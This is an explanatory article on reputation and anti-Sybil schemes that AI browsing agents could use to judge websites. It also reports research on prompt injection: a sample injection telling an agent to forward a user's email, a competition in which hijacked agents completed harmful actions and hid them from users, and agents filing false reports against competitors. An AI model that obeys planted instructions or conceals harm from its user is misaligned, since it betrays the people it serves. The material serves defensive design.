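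Links therefore contain information about which domains are bad, but 85 percent accuracy is far too low for blocking sites. The test had roughly equal numbers of reliable and unreliable domains. Among 10,000 sites with ten hostile ones, a model with 85 percent accuracy on both kinds would catch eight or nine hostile sites and wrongly flag about 1,500 others.

The links-only model also became less accurate on later data. After training on October's graph, it was right 73 percent of the time on October's domains but only 47.5 percent on November's. The accuracy of a model that also used text only fell from 81.4 to 81.2 percent. Kondrup and colleagues suggest that the graph changes too much from month to month, and only 19 percent of the links they recorded were present in all three months. The model's design may also have contributed, because it described each domain with random numbers. TrustRank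 might be less affected because it doesn't learn patterns from one month and apply them to the next, but it would need to be recalculated regularly.

Credibility and safety turned out to be different properties. A model trained only on misinformation labels was right 47.1 percent of the time on the full set, which is mostly phishing. We therefore shouldn't expect seeds taken from ratings of news sites to help a scheme detect fake shops.

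Monthly graphs also come too late to catch most phishing sites. The researchers also removed domains with fewer than three links. Common Crawl publishes PageRank scores for domains, but these don't start from trusted seeds, so link farms can inflate them.

### Giving more weight to higher-ranked pages

An AI system that reads several pages can also use a ranking to decide which of them to believe. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, built a defence of this kind for systems that answer questions from web search results:

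1. The system retrieves the top ten results in order of rank.
2. A language model answers the question ten times, using one page each time.
3. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions.
4. The system finds the largest group of pages whose answers don't contradict one another. If two groups are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked pages.
5. The language model writes the final answer from that group alone.

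For 50 results, the system instead draws small random samples of pages, favouring those with higher ranks, and compares the answers from each sample. The researchers placed a prompt injection in one result and measured how often GPT-4o-mini still answered correctly. These are the percentages for RealtimeQA, a set of factual questions:

| Setting | No attack | Attack in the first result | Attack in the last result |
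|---|---|---|---|
| 10 results, no defence | 77 | 49 | 64 |
| 10 results, with the defence | 76 | 70 | 76 |
| 50 results, no defence | 71 | 44 | 55 |
| 50 results, with the defence | 77 | 69 | 77 |

The defence prevented most of the damage from attacks and barely reduced accuracy when there was no attack. With 50 results, some of this protection came from ignoring low-ranked pages. Each result had 0.9 times the weight of the one above it, and the system made 40 draws, so the last result had about a 2 percent chance of being read, compared with 99 percent for the first.

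Shen and colleagues weighted each page by its position in the results. They mention PageRank as another possible source of weights, but their experiments didn't use real PageRank or TrustRank scores. Position is a risky substitute because the attackers behind the fake Python library and the fake DeBank pushed their sites high in search results, where the defence is weakest.

Also, the method detects an attack only if several pages answer the same question and the attack changes the answer. An agent filling in a form on a shop's website has only that shop's page, with no others to compare it against. If an attacker injects an instruction to answer correctly and then forward the user's email, the answer won't contradict the other pages, so the method will miss the attack.

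## Pooling agents' reports about sites: EigenTrust and Beta reputation

Links show which sites other site owners mention, but most of those owners have never bought anything from the sites they link to. Browsing agents could supply more direct evidence by reporting how each visit went, so that an agent about to pay an unfamiliar shop could check what happened to earlier customers. Online auctions and file-sharing networks have pooled such reports for decades, and the hardest part has been deciding how much to trust each rater.

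Most proposals still build on two methods from the early 2000s. EigenTrust gives more weight to raters who have high scores themselves. Beta reputation counts good and bad reports, and weights all raters equally unless the designer sets different weights.

### How EigenTrust works

Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed their method for networks in which people download files from one another's computers, known as peers. Malicious peers on these networks answered almost any request with a fake file. Each peer both provides files and rates the peers it downloads from. The calculation has four steps:

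1. Peer i subtracts its bad downloads from peer j from its good ones. The result is the local rating s_ij.
2. It replaces negative ratings with zero and divides each rating by the total, so that its ratings add up to 1. In symbols, c_ij = max(s_ij, 0) / (sum of max(s_ij, 0) over all j).
3. If a peer has no positive ratings to give, it trusts the pre-trusted peers instead. These are EigenTrust's seed set, such as the network's designers. The list p gives each of n pre-trusted peers 1/n and everyone else 0.
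4. Starting with t = p, the network repeats the calculation t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap until the scores stop changing.

Here t is the list of trust scores and C is the table of normalised ratings. Multiplying t by Cᵀ (C with its rows and columns swapped) adds up the ratings each peer has received, weighted by the raters' trust scores. The constant a, between 0 and 1, is the share of trust that goes directly to the pre-trusted peers in each round. The formula is the same as TrustRank's, with ratings in place of links and a in place of 1 − α. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

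Suppose a peer has had nine good downloads and one bad one from A, two good ones from B, and three bad ones from C. Its local ratings are 8, 2 and −3, which normalise to 0.8, 0.2 and 0. Normalising stops a malicious peer from gaining influence by giving a friend a million points, but it also gives C the same zero as an untried peer. Losing that distinction would be a serious problem for a browsing agent, because a shop with three complaints is riskier than one with no customers yet.

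### What the simulations found

Kamvar and colleagues simulated a network of 63 good peers, three of them pre-trusted, and added malicious peers, up to 70 percent of the total. When several peers offered a file, the downloader usually picked one at random, with better odds for those with more trust. Good peers sometimes passed on bad files by mistake, so about 5 percent of downloads were bad even without attackers.

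In one attack, the malicious peers always sent fake files and gave all their trust to one another. When they made up 40 percent of the network, about 87 percent of downloads were fake without EigenTrust and about 10 percent with it. EigenTrust still worked well when they made up 70 percent. But without the pre-trusted peers, the malicious peers could raise their own scores a great deal by trusting one another.

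The simulation assumed that nobody tampered with the calculation of the scores. In a network without a central server, several peers calculate each score and vote on the result. Kamvar and colleagues warn that a group with more than 40 percent of the peers could sway these votes. A browser company could avoid this problem by calculating the scores itself, but everyone would have to trust the company.

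EigenTrust did worse against peers that behaved well part of the time. With 20 malicious peers and 53 good ones, the attackers did the most damage when half of their files were genuine, which made 28 percent of all downloads fake. Kamvar and colleagues also describe a peer that sends a virus once in every 100 downloads, and acknowledge that EigenTrust doesn't address this attack. After 100 downloads, such a peer would have a local rating of 98, and an online shop that stole the card details of one customer in 100 would get the same rating.

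### What colluders gain

The formula shows why large groups of malicious peers gained so little. Call the colluders' total trust T. Let F be the trust they receive from honest raters, which is each honest rater's score multiplied by the share of its ratings that goes to colluders. If none of the colluders is pre-trusted and they rate only one another, all of T comes back to them in the next round along with F, reduced by the factor 1 − a:

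T = (1 − a)(T + F), so T = F × (1 − a)/a

With a = 0.2, the colluders hold four times the trust that honest raters give them. As with link farms under TrustRank, adding colluders makes no difference unless they attract more ratings from honest raters. Peers that always send fake files get almost no such ratings, so both F and T stay close to zero.

Colluders with even one honest admirer can do much better. Take a network with a = 0.2 and five raters. P is the only pre-trusted one and splits its trust equally between two honest raters, H1 and H2. H2 returns all its trust to P. H1 gives a share of its trust to the colluder M1 and the rest to P. M1 and its accomplice M2 trust only each other. The final scores depend on H1's mistake:

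| Rater | H1 gives M1 nothing | H1 gives M1 10% | H1 gives M1 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (pre-trusted) | 0.556 | 0.510 | 0.385 |
| H1 (honest) | 0.222 | 0.204 | 0.154 |
| H2 (honest) | 0.222 | 0.204 | 0.154 |
| M1 (colluder) | 0 | 0.045 | 0.171 |
| M2 (colluder) | 0 | 0.036 | 0.137 |
| Colluders' share of all trust | 0% | 8% | 31% |

In the last column, M1 outranks H1, the only honest rater that trusts it. This happens whenever H1 gives M1 more than 45 percent of its trust, which H1 may do because it has had several good experiences with M1.

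A larger a would limit the damage. With a = 0.5, the colluders' share in the last column falls from 31 to 8 percent. But half of all trust then comes directly from the pre-trusted list in every round, so the scores depend more on a few raters and less on everyone else.

### Attackers with two roles

In the most effective attack in the original simulations, one group of malicious peers, the spies, sent only genuine files and earned honest ratings. They then gave all their trust to a second group that sent only fakes. By providing about 500 genuine files, the attackers got other peers to download about 5,000 fake ones. When every malicious peer instead sent a mix of genuine and fake files, the same number of genuine files led to half as many fake downloads.

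Donato, Paniccia and colleagues (2007), in *New Metrics for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, tested this attack in a network with 100 good peers and five pre-trusted ones. They added two measures to EigenTrust. A peer's badness is the sum of the negative ratings it has received, weighted by the trust of the raters. A rater's dishonesty is the total badness of the peers it has rated. As worded, this would make an honest peer look dishonest for reporting a bad one, so the measure only makes sense if it counts favourable ratings alone. These are the percentages of downloads that were fake:

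| Attackers' share of the network | EigenTrust, ordinary collusion | EigenTrust, spies and accomplices | Spies and accomplices, with the two added measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 23 | 3 |
| 25% | 7 | 39 | 3 |
| 50% | 10 | 56 | 2 |
| 70% | 15.5 | 60 | 2 |

The added measures catch spies because a spy has to vouch for peers that others have complained about. These measures depend on honest peers recognizing and reporting fake files. Donato and colleagues also had no defence against colluders who falsely complain about honest peers, and left that problem for later work.

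A similar attack on a scheme for browsing agents would be easy to set up. A rater could build a reputation for reliability by filing thousands of accurate reports about well-known shops, and then praise a single fake shop.

*TrustFlow* spreads reputation among AI agents and gives each agent a separate reputation for each subject, so praise for an agent's medical answers does little to raise its reputation in finance. It also counts a paid job three times as much as an unpaid one. In a test with 50 agents, the attacks included a pair of malicious agents and a ring of five that endorsed one another. The attacks lowered precision by at most 4 percentage points, from 78 percent. But precision was the share of the top five results that worked in the right field, whether or not they were honest. The ring of five raised it by 2 points, so the test is weak evidence that TrustFlow keeps malicious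 agents out.

### Websites don't rate anyone

EigenTrust relies on the assumption that peers who provide good files also give honest ratings. Spies violate this assumption, but it still gives the network a way to judge raters by the files they provide. A scheme for browsing agents can't judge its raters this way, because the agents only rate websites and don't provide anything that could be rated in turn.

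If we put agents and websites in the same table anyway, only the pre-trusted agents would have trust to pass on, because nobody rates the agents. They would pass it to the sites they have rated. The sites don't rate anyone, so step 3 of the algorithm would return their trust to the pre-trusted agents. Every other agent would have a score of zero, so a million of them could report that a shop had stolen their users' money without changing the shop's score. The calculation would amount to an average of the pre-trusted agents' ratings.

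The scheme therefore needs a separate estimate of each rater's honesty. It also needs a way to combine the weighted reports, which Beta reputation provides.

### Beta reputation

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, treat each transaction as a trial that can go well or badly. If a seller has had r good outcomes and s bad ones, the expected chance that the next one will be good is:

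(r + 1)/(r + s + 2)

Beta reputation is named after the beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a probability. The score is the share of good outcomes after adding 1 to the counts of both good and bad outcomes, so a seller without reports scores 0.5. Seven good outcomes and one bad one give 8/10, or 0.8, while 700 good and 100 bad give about 0.87. Unlike EigenTrust's normalised ratings, the two counts distinguish a site with complaints from one that nobody has visited.

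Beta reputation combines reports from several raters by adding up their counts, which is correct only if the reports are independent. Jøsang and Ismail also give old reports less weight over time, and suggest giving more weight to more expensive transactions, so that a seller can't build a reputation on trivial sales and then cheat on a large one. They describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two had good ratings from honest sales and from rating each other.

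Their method for discounting unreliable raters would suit a scheme in which agents rate websites. Say that a rater has been right R times and wrong S times, and that it now reports r good visits and s bad ones to a particular site. The scheme counts the good visits as:

2Rr / ((S + 2)(r + s + 2) + 2R)

The same formula gives the count for bad visits, with s instead of r in the numerator. If a rater with eight correct reports and no wrong ones reports ten good visits, they count as four. If the rater has also been wrong eight times, they count as about 1.2, and if it has no record, they count as zero. To keep one rater from having too much influence by reporting many good visits, the formula limits a rater's visits to a total count of 2R/(S + 2). This limit is eight for the rater with no wrong reports and 1.6 for the one with eight.

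A spy could still raise R by filing accurate reports about famous sites. The scheme should therefore give a rater little credit for reporting that amazon.com is safe and much more for correctly reporting on a site that others have not yet judged.

### How Cairn scores a website or tool

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* describes Cairn, a reputation service that applies Beta reputation to the tools, data sources (including websites) and other agents that AI agents use. An agent looks up a site's score before using the site and submits a rating afterwards. The rating s runs from 0 for harmful to 1 for flawless, and its weight w is 1 if the agent used the site directly or 0.5 if it only inspected it.

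Cairn keeps two numbers for each entry, α for good evidence and β for bad, which both start at 1. When a new rating arrives, it updates them as follows:

1. Old evidence fades by half every three days. If Δt days have passed since the last rating, α becomes 1 + (α − 1) × 2^(−Δt/3), and β changes in the same way.
2. The new rating adds ws to α and w(1 − s) to β.
3. The mean is μ = α/(α + β), and the amount of evidence is n = α + β − 2.
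4. The confidence is c = n/(n + 3).
5. The final score is cμ + (1 − c)/2, which pulls the mean towards 0.5 when there is little evidence.

If the first rating for a new site is the worst possible, then α = 1, β = 2, μ = 1/3 and c = 1/4, so the score drops only from 0.5 to 0.458. Bringing it down to 0.25 takes six such ratings in quick succession. One malicious report therefore does little damage to an honest shop, but one accurate report of fraud also does little to protect the next visitor.

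The three-day half-life makes sense for measuring whether an online service is working this week, but it is much too short for fraud. If ten agents report that a shop stole their card details, its score falls to 0.18. Without further reports, the score rises to 0.44 after nine days and almost exactly 0.5 after a month, so a fraudulent shop could restore its score by closing for a few weeks. Domains with confirmed fraud should instead go on a blocklist whose entries don't expire automatically.

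Fast forgetting also hurts honest sites with few visitors. By default, Cairn recommends only entries with a confidence of at least 0.3. A site that receives one perfect rating a week never reaches that threshold, because its confidence peaks at 0.294 right after each rating. An agent can still look the site up directly, but would find a score of only 0.56.

Cairn also combines ratings for addresses that lead to the same kind of page into one entry, so the comments on every post of a site can share one score. This collects evidence faster, but a malicious comment on one post then affects the score for comments on all the others.

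### Testing Cairn against dishonest raters

Cairn's developers tested its scoring formula on simulated agents that asked one another for answers and then rated the results. Some of the agents gave wrong answers, some filed false ratings, and some did both. Without false ratings, the scores of unreliable agents came within 0.017 of their true success rates on average.

In one attack, dishonest agents gave every other agent the lowest rating. While they were in the minority, the system classified almost no honest agents as bad. As their number approached that of the honest agents, it abruptly began to classify nearly all the honest ones as bad. Colluders who praised one another and gave everyone else the lowest rating also failed while in the minority, but succeeded once they outnumbered the honest agents.

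EigenTrust kept working when 70 percent of peers were malicious because its trust started from pre-trusted peers. Cairn's formula doesn't estimate how honest a rater is, so the side with more ratings wins. An extension of Beta reputation discards ratings that differ too much from the majority, but it too works only when most ratings are fair, and anyone who can easily create fake raters can outnumber the honest ones.

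Cairn dealt better with agents that answered correctly at first and then started giving wrong answers. It detected 95 percent of them during the simulation and the rest when the developers let it run longer. Other agents mostly stopped calling on a flagged agent until its bad record faded. Then they tried it again, and Cairn flagged it again. A fraudulent shop that went through the same cycle would defraud new customers each time.

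All the rated parties in these tests were simulated agents, and the rater always knew whether an answer was right. A browsing agent often can't tell whether a website has treated it honestly. The tests therefore show how the formula handles lying raters, but not how well Cairn would detect malicious websites.

The Moltbook field study found that upvotes were almost unrelated to a language model's ratings of agents' comments. A second model rated 3,306 of the comments and largely agreed with the first (r = 0.85), so the ratings were not peculiar to one model. But the study had different limitations: most of the low-rated agents were lazy or self-promoting rather than malicious, and the study didn't pool reports from independent raters, some of whom might lie.

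Cairn's collection was still small, with 933 ratings of 218 tools and data sources. Its search was also worse at finding those with poor ratings. When the developers searched for a task that an agent had carried out, the tool or source the agent had used appeared in the top five results 72 percent of the time, but only 34 percent of the time when that tool or source had mostly negative ratings. An agent therefore shouldn't conclude that a site is safe just because a search returns no complaints about it.

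### Tying reports to real transactions

A much larger system already collects ratings of AI agents. By May 2026, the ERC-8004 registries that Xiong and colleagues studied had gathered more than 150,000 feedback records on three blockchains. Each rater chooses what a number measures, such as uptime or success rate, so the average may be meaningless.

*AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for authorizing payments between agents, reports that over 98 percent of the records on each blockchain lack both a declared proof of payment and a link to a task. One top rating is enough to lift the median rated agent above a trust threshold of 90. In Cairn, one perfect rating would move a new entry only from 0.5 to 0.542. Xiong and colleagues also flagged between 59 and 91 percent of the reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as probable fakes working together.

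A scheme for rating shops could require proof of payment with every report. A competitor would then have to buy something before complaining. But a fake shop could still buy its own products to praise itself, since it would get most of the money back. The requirement would also exclude reports from agents that only read a page, including an agent that noticed an injection and left.

### Estimating how honest a rater is

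AI agents may file false reports even if nobody tells them to. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated groups in which half the agents were meant to follow the rules and half were bad actors. An agent could report another for breaking a rule, and a single report removed the accused agent. Some of the bad actors were models the researchers had trained on bad medical advice and insecure code, which had nothing to do with the simulation.

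In two settings, where the agents competed for social media attention or chatbot customers, the models trained on bad advice and code filed many false reports against their competitors, and honest agents disappeared almost as fast as bad ones. In a third setting, where the agents shared a fishery, the same models mostly filed accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that they did so because overfishing by others would reduce their own catch. An agent working for an online shop is more like the agents in the first two settings, since it gains whenever a competitor loses its good score.

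Ye and Steinhardt's most robust method kept a reliability score for each agent and increased the penalty for each further false report. It caught the same share of bad agents as removing every reported agent, but removed half as many honest ones. To use this method for websites, a scheme would have to find out which reports were false. It could compare old reports with later blocklist entries, payment disputes and investigations, but that evidence might take weeks to arrive and would never cover most small sites.

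### Agents that don't know they were attacked

An honest rater may also file a false report because the site has deceived or hijacked it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants tried to make agents do something harmful and hide it from the user. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent carry out the harmful action. In 34 of the 41 scenarios, the agent's final reply also had to pass a check for signs of the attack.

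Participants carried out 8,648 successful attacks, with success rates ranging from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates would probably be lower on the web, because the participants could read the agent's whole conversation and knew which action to trigger. The models also date from 2025. But the competition shows that a hijacked agent can complete a harmful action and then tell its user that everything went well. Dziemian and colleagues didn't ask the agents to rate the sites or services involved, but an agent that hides the harm from its user is unlikely to report it to a reputation service.

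The effect on a website's score could be large. Suppose 1,000 agents visit a malicious page that tries to hijack all of them. It hijacks 50, and another 900 ignore the injection without noticing it. All 950 report a good visit. The remaining 50 notice the attack and give the lowest rating. On a scale from 0 to 1, the page's average is 0.95. In this hypothetical case, the average measures how rarely agents notice an attack. A scheme designed for safety should trigger an investigation after a few credible warnings, however many good reports the site has.

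Copies of the same agent share the same weaknesses, so their reports aren't independent. Beta reputation would treat a thousand identical mistakes as strong evidence that a site is safe. A scheme could limit the combined weight of reports from agents built on the same model. A site may also attack only one type of agent, so an agent should give extra weight to warnings from agents of its own type.

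Cairn partly avoids relying on the agent's own opinion. After a web search or tool call, a separate small model reads an excerpt of the result and writes the rating, with instructions to give the lowest score to any content that tries to command the agent. But *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* acknowledges that short phrases in the excerpt could steer this model too. The model would also miss an injection outside the excerpt.

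Even the most careful model cannot detect some harms during the visit, such as a fake shop's failure to deliver. A report filed right after payment should therefore carry little weight until the delivery date has passed, and the user should be able to correct the report.

The operator of a scheme could also send out test agents with invented card numbers and email addresses, each used on only one site. If someone later tries to charge one of the cards, the operator knows which site leaked it, whatever the agent reported. These test agents would be well suited to be the pre-trusted raters that EigenTrust needs. But they would miss sites that recognize and avoid them, and sites that wait for a more valuable customer.

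## Keeping fake identities from swaying the score

The operator's own test agents could visit only a small share of the web, so a scheme that pools reports would still depend on raters the operator knows nothing about. One person could control thousands of these raters. Creating many identities to gain influence in a system that counts identities is called a Sybil attack.

A dishonest shop could use fake identities in two ways. Fake sites could link to it, which would raise its score in a scheme based on links. Fake raters could report that it delivered the goods, or that a competitor did not. The prices are very different:

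| Fake identity | Approximate price | Price of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A site with its own .com domain | $10 to $15 a year | $10,000 to $15,000 a year |
| A site on a free hosting service | Nothing, apart from the work of signing up | Nothing, apart from the work |
| A rater with a free account for an AI agent | Nothing, apart from an email address or phone number | The price of the addresses or numbers |
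| A rater with a paid AI subscription | $20 a month | $20,000 a month |
| A rater that files one report in an ERC-8004 registry on the Base blockchain | $0.0027 | $2.70, plus fees for funding the wallets |

The last price comes from Xiong and colleagues, who also found median costs of $0.0042 on BNB Chain and $0.055 on Ethereum. The median agent on Base had received only $0.70 in payments, which was still 259 times the cost of a fake report.

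Fake sites cost an attacker money only if the scheme counts each registered domain as one site. If it counts every hostname separately, the attacker can build a link farm on free hosting.

### Douceur's argument

A domain registry is already a kind of identity authority, since it ensures that no two owners hold the same name. But it doesn't stop one owner from holding a thousand names. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), argued that a large system can't reliably prevent this without a trusted authority.

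In Douceur's model, strangers communicate only by sending messages, and an identity can be just a cryptographic key. A participant can test a new identity directly or rely on identities it has already accepted.

A direct test sets a task that one machine couldn't do for two identities at once, such as solving a puzzle within ten seconds. It has two weaknesses:

- An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as ρ identities. If the puzzle has to be easy enough for a cheap phone, someone who rents 500 times as much computing power can pass as 500 raters.
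- Everyone has to take the test at the same time. Otherwise the attacker can pass it under one name, then use the same machine to pass it under the next, and so on without limit.

Vouching has similar problems. Suppose the scheme accepts any identity that 20 accepted identities vouch for:

- An attacker who gets 20 fakes accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others.
- If honest participants run their tests at different times, an attacker with a single cheap phone can present a different identity to each group of 20. With 10,000 honest participants, that makes 500 fakes, each with enough vouchers.

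Douceur concludes that identities can be kept apart only if everyone has nearly equal resources, everyone tests all identities at the same time, and the number of vouchers required exceeds the number of bad participants. None of these conditions is realistic for browsing agents, which run on anything from phones to data centres and could join at any time.

A trusted authority could in principle prevent fake identities, but *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur doesn't explain how the authority would ensure that each party gets only one identity. Many later designs therefore try to limit what fake identities can gain instead of keeping them all out. Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) take this approach in *MeritRank* because they see a trade-off between resisting Sybil attacks, working without a trusted party, and suiting many kinds of network.

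Christiano (2014), in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, proposes a protocol that limits the damage each malicious user can do. If identities are free to create, an attacker can make a thousand fakes that each do the permitted amount of damage, so the limit has to apply to the attacker as a whole.

### Why a score needs a trusted starting point

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, asked whether a scoring formula could make extra identities useless. They proved that this is impossible under the following premises:

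1. The scores depend only on who trusts whom, and how much.
2. The formula is symmetric, meaning that it treats all identities alike. If two identities swapped places in the network, they would also swap scores.
3. The formula isn't trivial, so it doesn't just give everyone the same score.
4. An attacker can add identities and choose how much they trust one another.

The proof works by copying the network. Suppose there are ten sites and the attacker owns the one with the lowest score. The attacker creates ten fake sites that link to one another exactly as the real ten do, so the network now consists of two identical halves. A symmetric formula must give the fake copy of the top site the same score as the real one, which moves the attacker from last place to a tie for first.

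*Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016) gives a stronger version of the theorem, in which one extra identity is enough for an attacker to defeat any symmetric formula.

PageRank is symmetric, which is why link farms work against it. Beta reputation is also symmetric when it weights all raters equally. *TrustFlow* gives each agent some starting reputation based on the content it has published, so it isn't strictly symmetric. But an attacker can publish content under many names, so this doesn't provide a trusted starting point.

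Resisting fake identities requires dropping the second premise and measuring trust from a chosen node, such as the user's own agent or a set of sites that someone has inspected. Copying the network then doesn't help an attacker, because the copy doesn't contain the trusted node. This change is not sufficient, however. TrustRank starts from trusted seeds, yet an attacker can still raise a site's score by adding a helper site that links back to it.

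### Max-flow trust

Max-flow trust removes this gain by treating each link of trust as a pipe with a limited capacity. An identity's score is the most trust that could flow to it from the trusted node. This always equals the smallest total capacity of any set of links whose removal would cut the identity off from that node.

Suppose the user's agent, A, trusts B with a capacity of 10 and C with a capacity of 5. B trusts C with a capacity of 3 and mistakenly trusts M, an attacker, with a capacity of 2. M has created fake identities that all trust one another with a capacity of 1,000.

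| Score | With one fake | With 1,000 fakes |
|---|---|---|
| B | 10 | 10 |
| C | 8 | 8 |
| M | 2 | 2 |
| Each fake | 2 | 2 |
| Sum of the fakes' separate scores | 2 | 2,000 |
| Flow to all the fakes at once | 2 | 2 |

All trust that reaches M or its fakes must pass through the attack edge from B to M, which has a capacity of 2. So however many fakes there are, none can score higher than M.

But the fakes' separate scores add up to 2,000, which is dangerous if they all report on the same shop. If the scheme weights each report by its rater's score, the fakes have 2,000 of the 2,018 points held by B, C and the fakes, or 99 percent. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) identify this weakness of max-flow in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*.

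The scheme should instead calculate one flow from A to all the raters at once. A can send out 15 units in total, and at most 2 of them can reach the fakes, so the fakes get no more than about 13 percent of the weight. SumUp, a vote-counting system, works in a similar way.

An attacker can also use fake identities to lower a rival's score. Suppose A trusts M with 5 and a rival, R, with 1, and M trusts R with 5. Under max-flow, R scores 6 and M scores 5. M can split into two unlinked identities, one that receives A's trust and another that trusts R. R's score drops to 1, so M ranks higher. This is why Loiseau says max-flow protects scores but not rankings, although Stannat and colleagues say it protects both.

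PathRank, another method that Loiseau describes, protects both. It ranks identities by their shortest path from the trusted node, counting stronger links as shorter. An attacker can't be on the shortest path to anyone who ranks above it, so it can't lower their rank. But PathRank uses only the best path, so a second independent recommendation may not raise a site's score.

### Using payments as links

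*AgentValve* turns max-flow trust into a spending limit. An agent can pay a seller only if the paths between them have enough free capacity. The payment reserves that capacity until the buyer gives feedback. Good or neutral feedback frees it, and bad feedback uses it up permanently.

If honest agents have two links to an attacker's group, each with a capacity of $10, they can have at most $20 at risk there at once. In tests on a network built from Ethereum transactions, this limit held against up to 10,000 fake identities.

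The attacker could also pose as a buyer and complain about honest sellers to use up their capacity. But it must first gain some capacity of its own by paying an honest seller and leaving good feedback. AgentValve also limits the number of links in a path. If the maximum is four, each dollar the attacker pays to honest sellers can destroy at most $3 of capacity between honest agents.

The spending limit depends on buyers noticing fraud. If a hijacked agent reports that everything went well, the capacity becomes free and the attacker can take the same $20 again. Approving a typical payment also costs between $0.04 and $0.21, which is too much for very small purchases.

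*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses past payments to measure trust, so agents don't have to rate anyone. The researchers collected 66 million payments made between March and August 2026 through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for a service as part of a web request. The payments totaled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent.

In Anduin, trust passes from a buyer to the providers it has paid, then to their other customers, and then to the other providers those customers have paid. Suppose an agent has paid a weather service $6, and another customer has paid the weather service $5 and a map service $8. That customer can pass on up to $5 of the agent's trust to the map service, because the smallest payment on the path sets the limit.

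Payments between an attacker's fake identities cost little more than the transaction fees, since the money stays with the attacker. But to pass on $5 of trust, the fake identities must pay $5 to the weather or translation service. In the strict max-flow version, no provider can score more than the $10 the agent has spent.

Ramji and colleagues tested their methods on 813 buyers. Their best method correctly predicted the provider a buyer would choose next for 23.6 percent of buyers, compared with 3.7 percent for a simple count of each provider's customers. To manipulate the ratings, an attacker had to spend 20 percent as much as the targeted buyers had, compared with 0.9 percent under a standard method that counts shared customers.

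Twenty percent may not be much, however. The average buyer in the full dataset spent about $37, so a fifth is less than $8. This might deter someone who sells one-cent services, but not someone who wants to steal a card number. If the known providers were ordinary shops, the attacker could also recover some of the money by reselling the goods it bought from them.

Anduin also assumes that the attacker doesn't control any provider the buyer has already paid, so it offers little protection against a shop that behaves well at first. The test measured whether Anduin could predict a buyer's next choice, but didn't check whether that choice was safe.

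### SybilGuard, SybilLimit and SybilRank

Researchers have also tried to detect fake identities from the pattern of links in a social network. An attacker can create any number of links among its own fakes, but it needs honest people to accept links with them. If few do, only a small number of links, called attack edges, connect the fakes to everyone else. A short random walk from friend to friend, starting at an honest person, will then rarely reach a fake.

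SybilGuard, from 2006, uses this to decide whether to accept a newcomer:

1. Each participant chooses a fixed random rule for passing on walks. For example, a walk that arrives from Ann always continues to Bob. Two walks that cross the same link in the same direction therefore follow the same path from then on.
2. The person doing the checking and the newcomer each start walks of about √n × log n steps, where n is the number of participants.
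3. The checker accepts the newcomer if their walks meet.

The walks of two honest people will almost certainly meet if the network is well connected. Walks from fake identities can reach the honest part of the network only through attack edges, and all the walks that enter through one edge then follow the same path. This limits the fakes accepted per attack edge to about the length of a walk, which was roughly 2,000 steps in experiments with a million participants.

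SybilLimit, from 2008, uses many short walks instead of a few long ones, and checks only whether two walks end on the same link. This reduced the number of accepted fakes to about ten per attack edge. An attacker with 100 attack edges could still get about 1,000 fakes accepted.

SybilRank, from 2012, ranks all accounts at once. Like TrustRank, it starts with trusted seeds and spreads their trust along links, but it stops after about log n rounds, before much trust leaks through the attack edges. It then divides each account's trust by its number of friends, so that popular accounts don't have an advantage, and sends the lowest-ranked accounts to human reviewers.

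Tuenti, a Spanish social network with about 11 million users, tested SybilRank on its own accounts. About 90 percent of the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts were fake, compared with only about 5 percent of the accounts that reviewers checked because users had reported them. This is strong evidence that SybilRank can direct reviewers to fake accounts, but it doesn't show what share of all fake accounts SybilRank found.

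### Fakes or just another community

These methods calculate trust differently, but they all favour accounts closely connected to a trusted one, so in effect they detect that account's community.

Suppose a trusted account belongs to a community of 500 honest people. Two links connect this community to another honest community of 500, and two more connect it to a group of 500 fake accounts with the same internal links. A method that uses only links can't distinguish the two outside groups, so it must accept both or reject both. Real social networks often consist of many such loosely connected communities.

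SybilRank can reduce this problem by choosing seeds in many communities, but someone has to find these communities and check the seeds. A more modest approach is to accept only accounts in the trusted account's own community, but this leaves out honest people in other communities.

The methods also fail if attack edges are easy to get. Many people accept friend requests from strangers, and a fake account with enough honest friends looks much like a real one.

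Links between websites fit both assumptions poorly. Many sites in the AltaVista crawl had no incoming links, so they were not part of a well-connected network. Attackers can also easily create attack edges by posting a comment, paying for a link or buying an expired domain.

SybilGuard, SybilLimit and SybilRank also assume that both sides have agreed to each link. A website can link to any other without permission, so if a scheme ignored the direction of links, an attacker could give each fake site any number of attack edges. Counting only mutual links would fix this, but it would discard most of the web's links, including nearly all links from public institutions to small shops.

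Browsing agents have no natural network of friends. Payments could connect them, but an attacker can create a link to an honest provider by paying it a cent. Anduin therefore counts the amount of money paid instead of the number of links.

### Making identities costly or attested

A scheme can also make each identity harder to get, or have someone vouch for it. Every way of doing this has a cost in privacy or gives someone power over who can take part:

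| Method | What each fake needs | Cost in privacy | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | Money that the rater can lose | Links a rater's reports to a wallet or bank account | Whoever settles disputes, and raters with more money |
| Proof of personhood | Another person's credential | May require identity documents or a body scan | The issuer, which can refuse people |
| Vouching by agent vendors | Another customer account | The vendor may learn which sites each customer reports on | A few large vendors |
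| Signed requests | A key that the scheme recognizes | Sites can identify the agent's vendor on every visit | Whoever decides which keys to recognize |
| Open on-chain registries | A wallet and a small fee | Reports are public and permanent | Platforms that register many identities |

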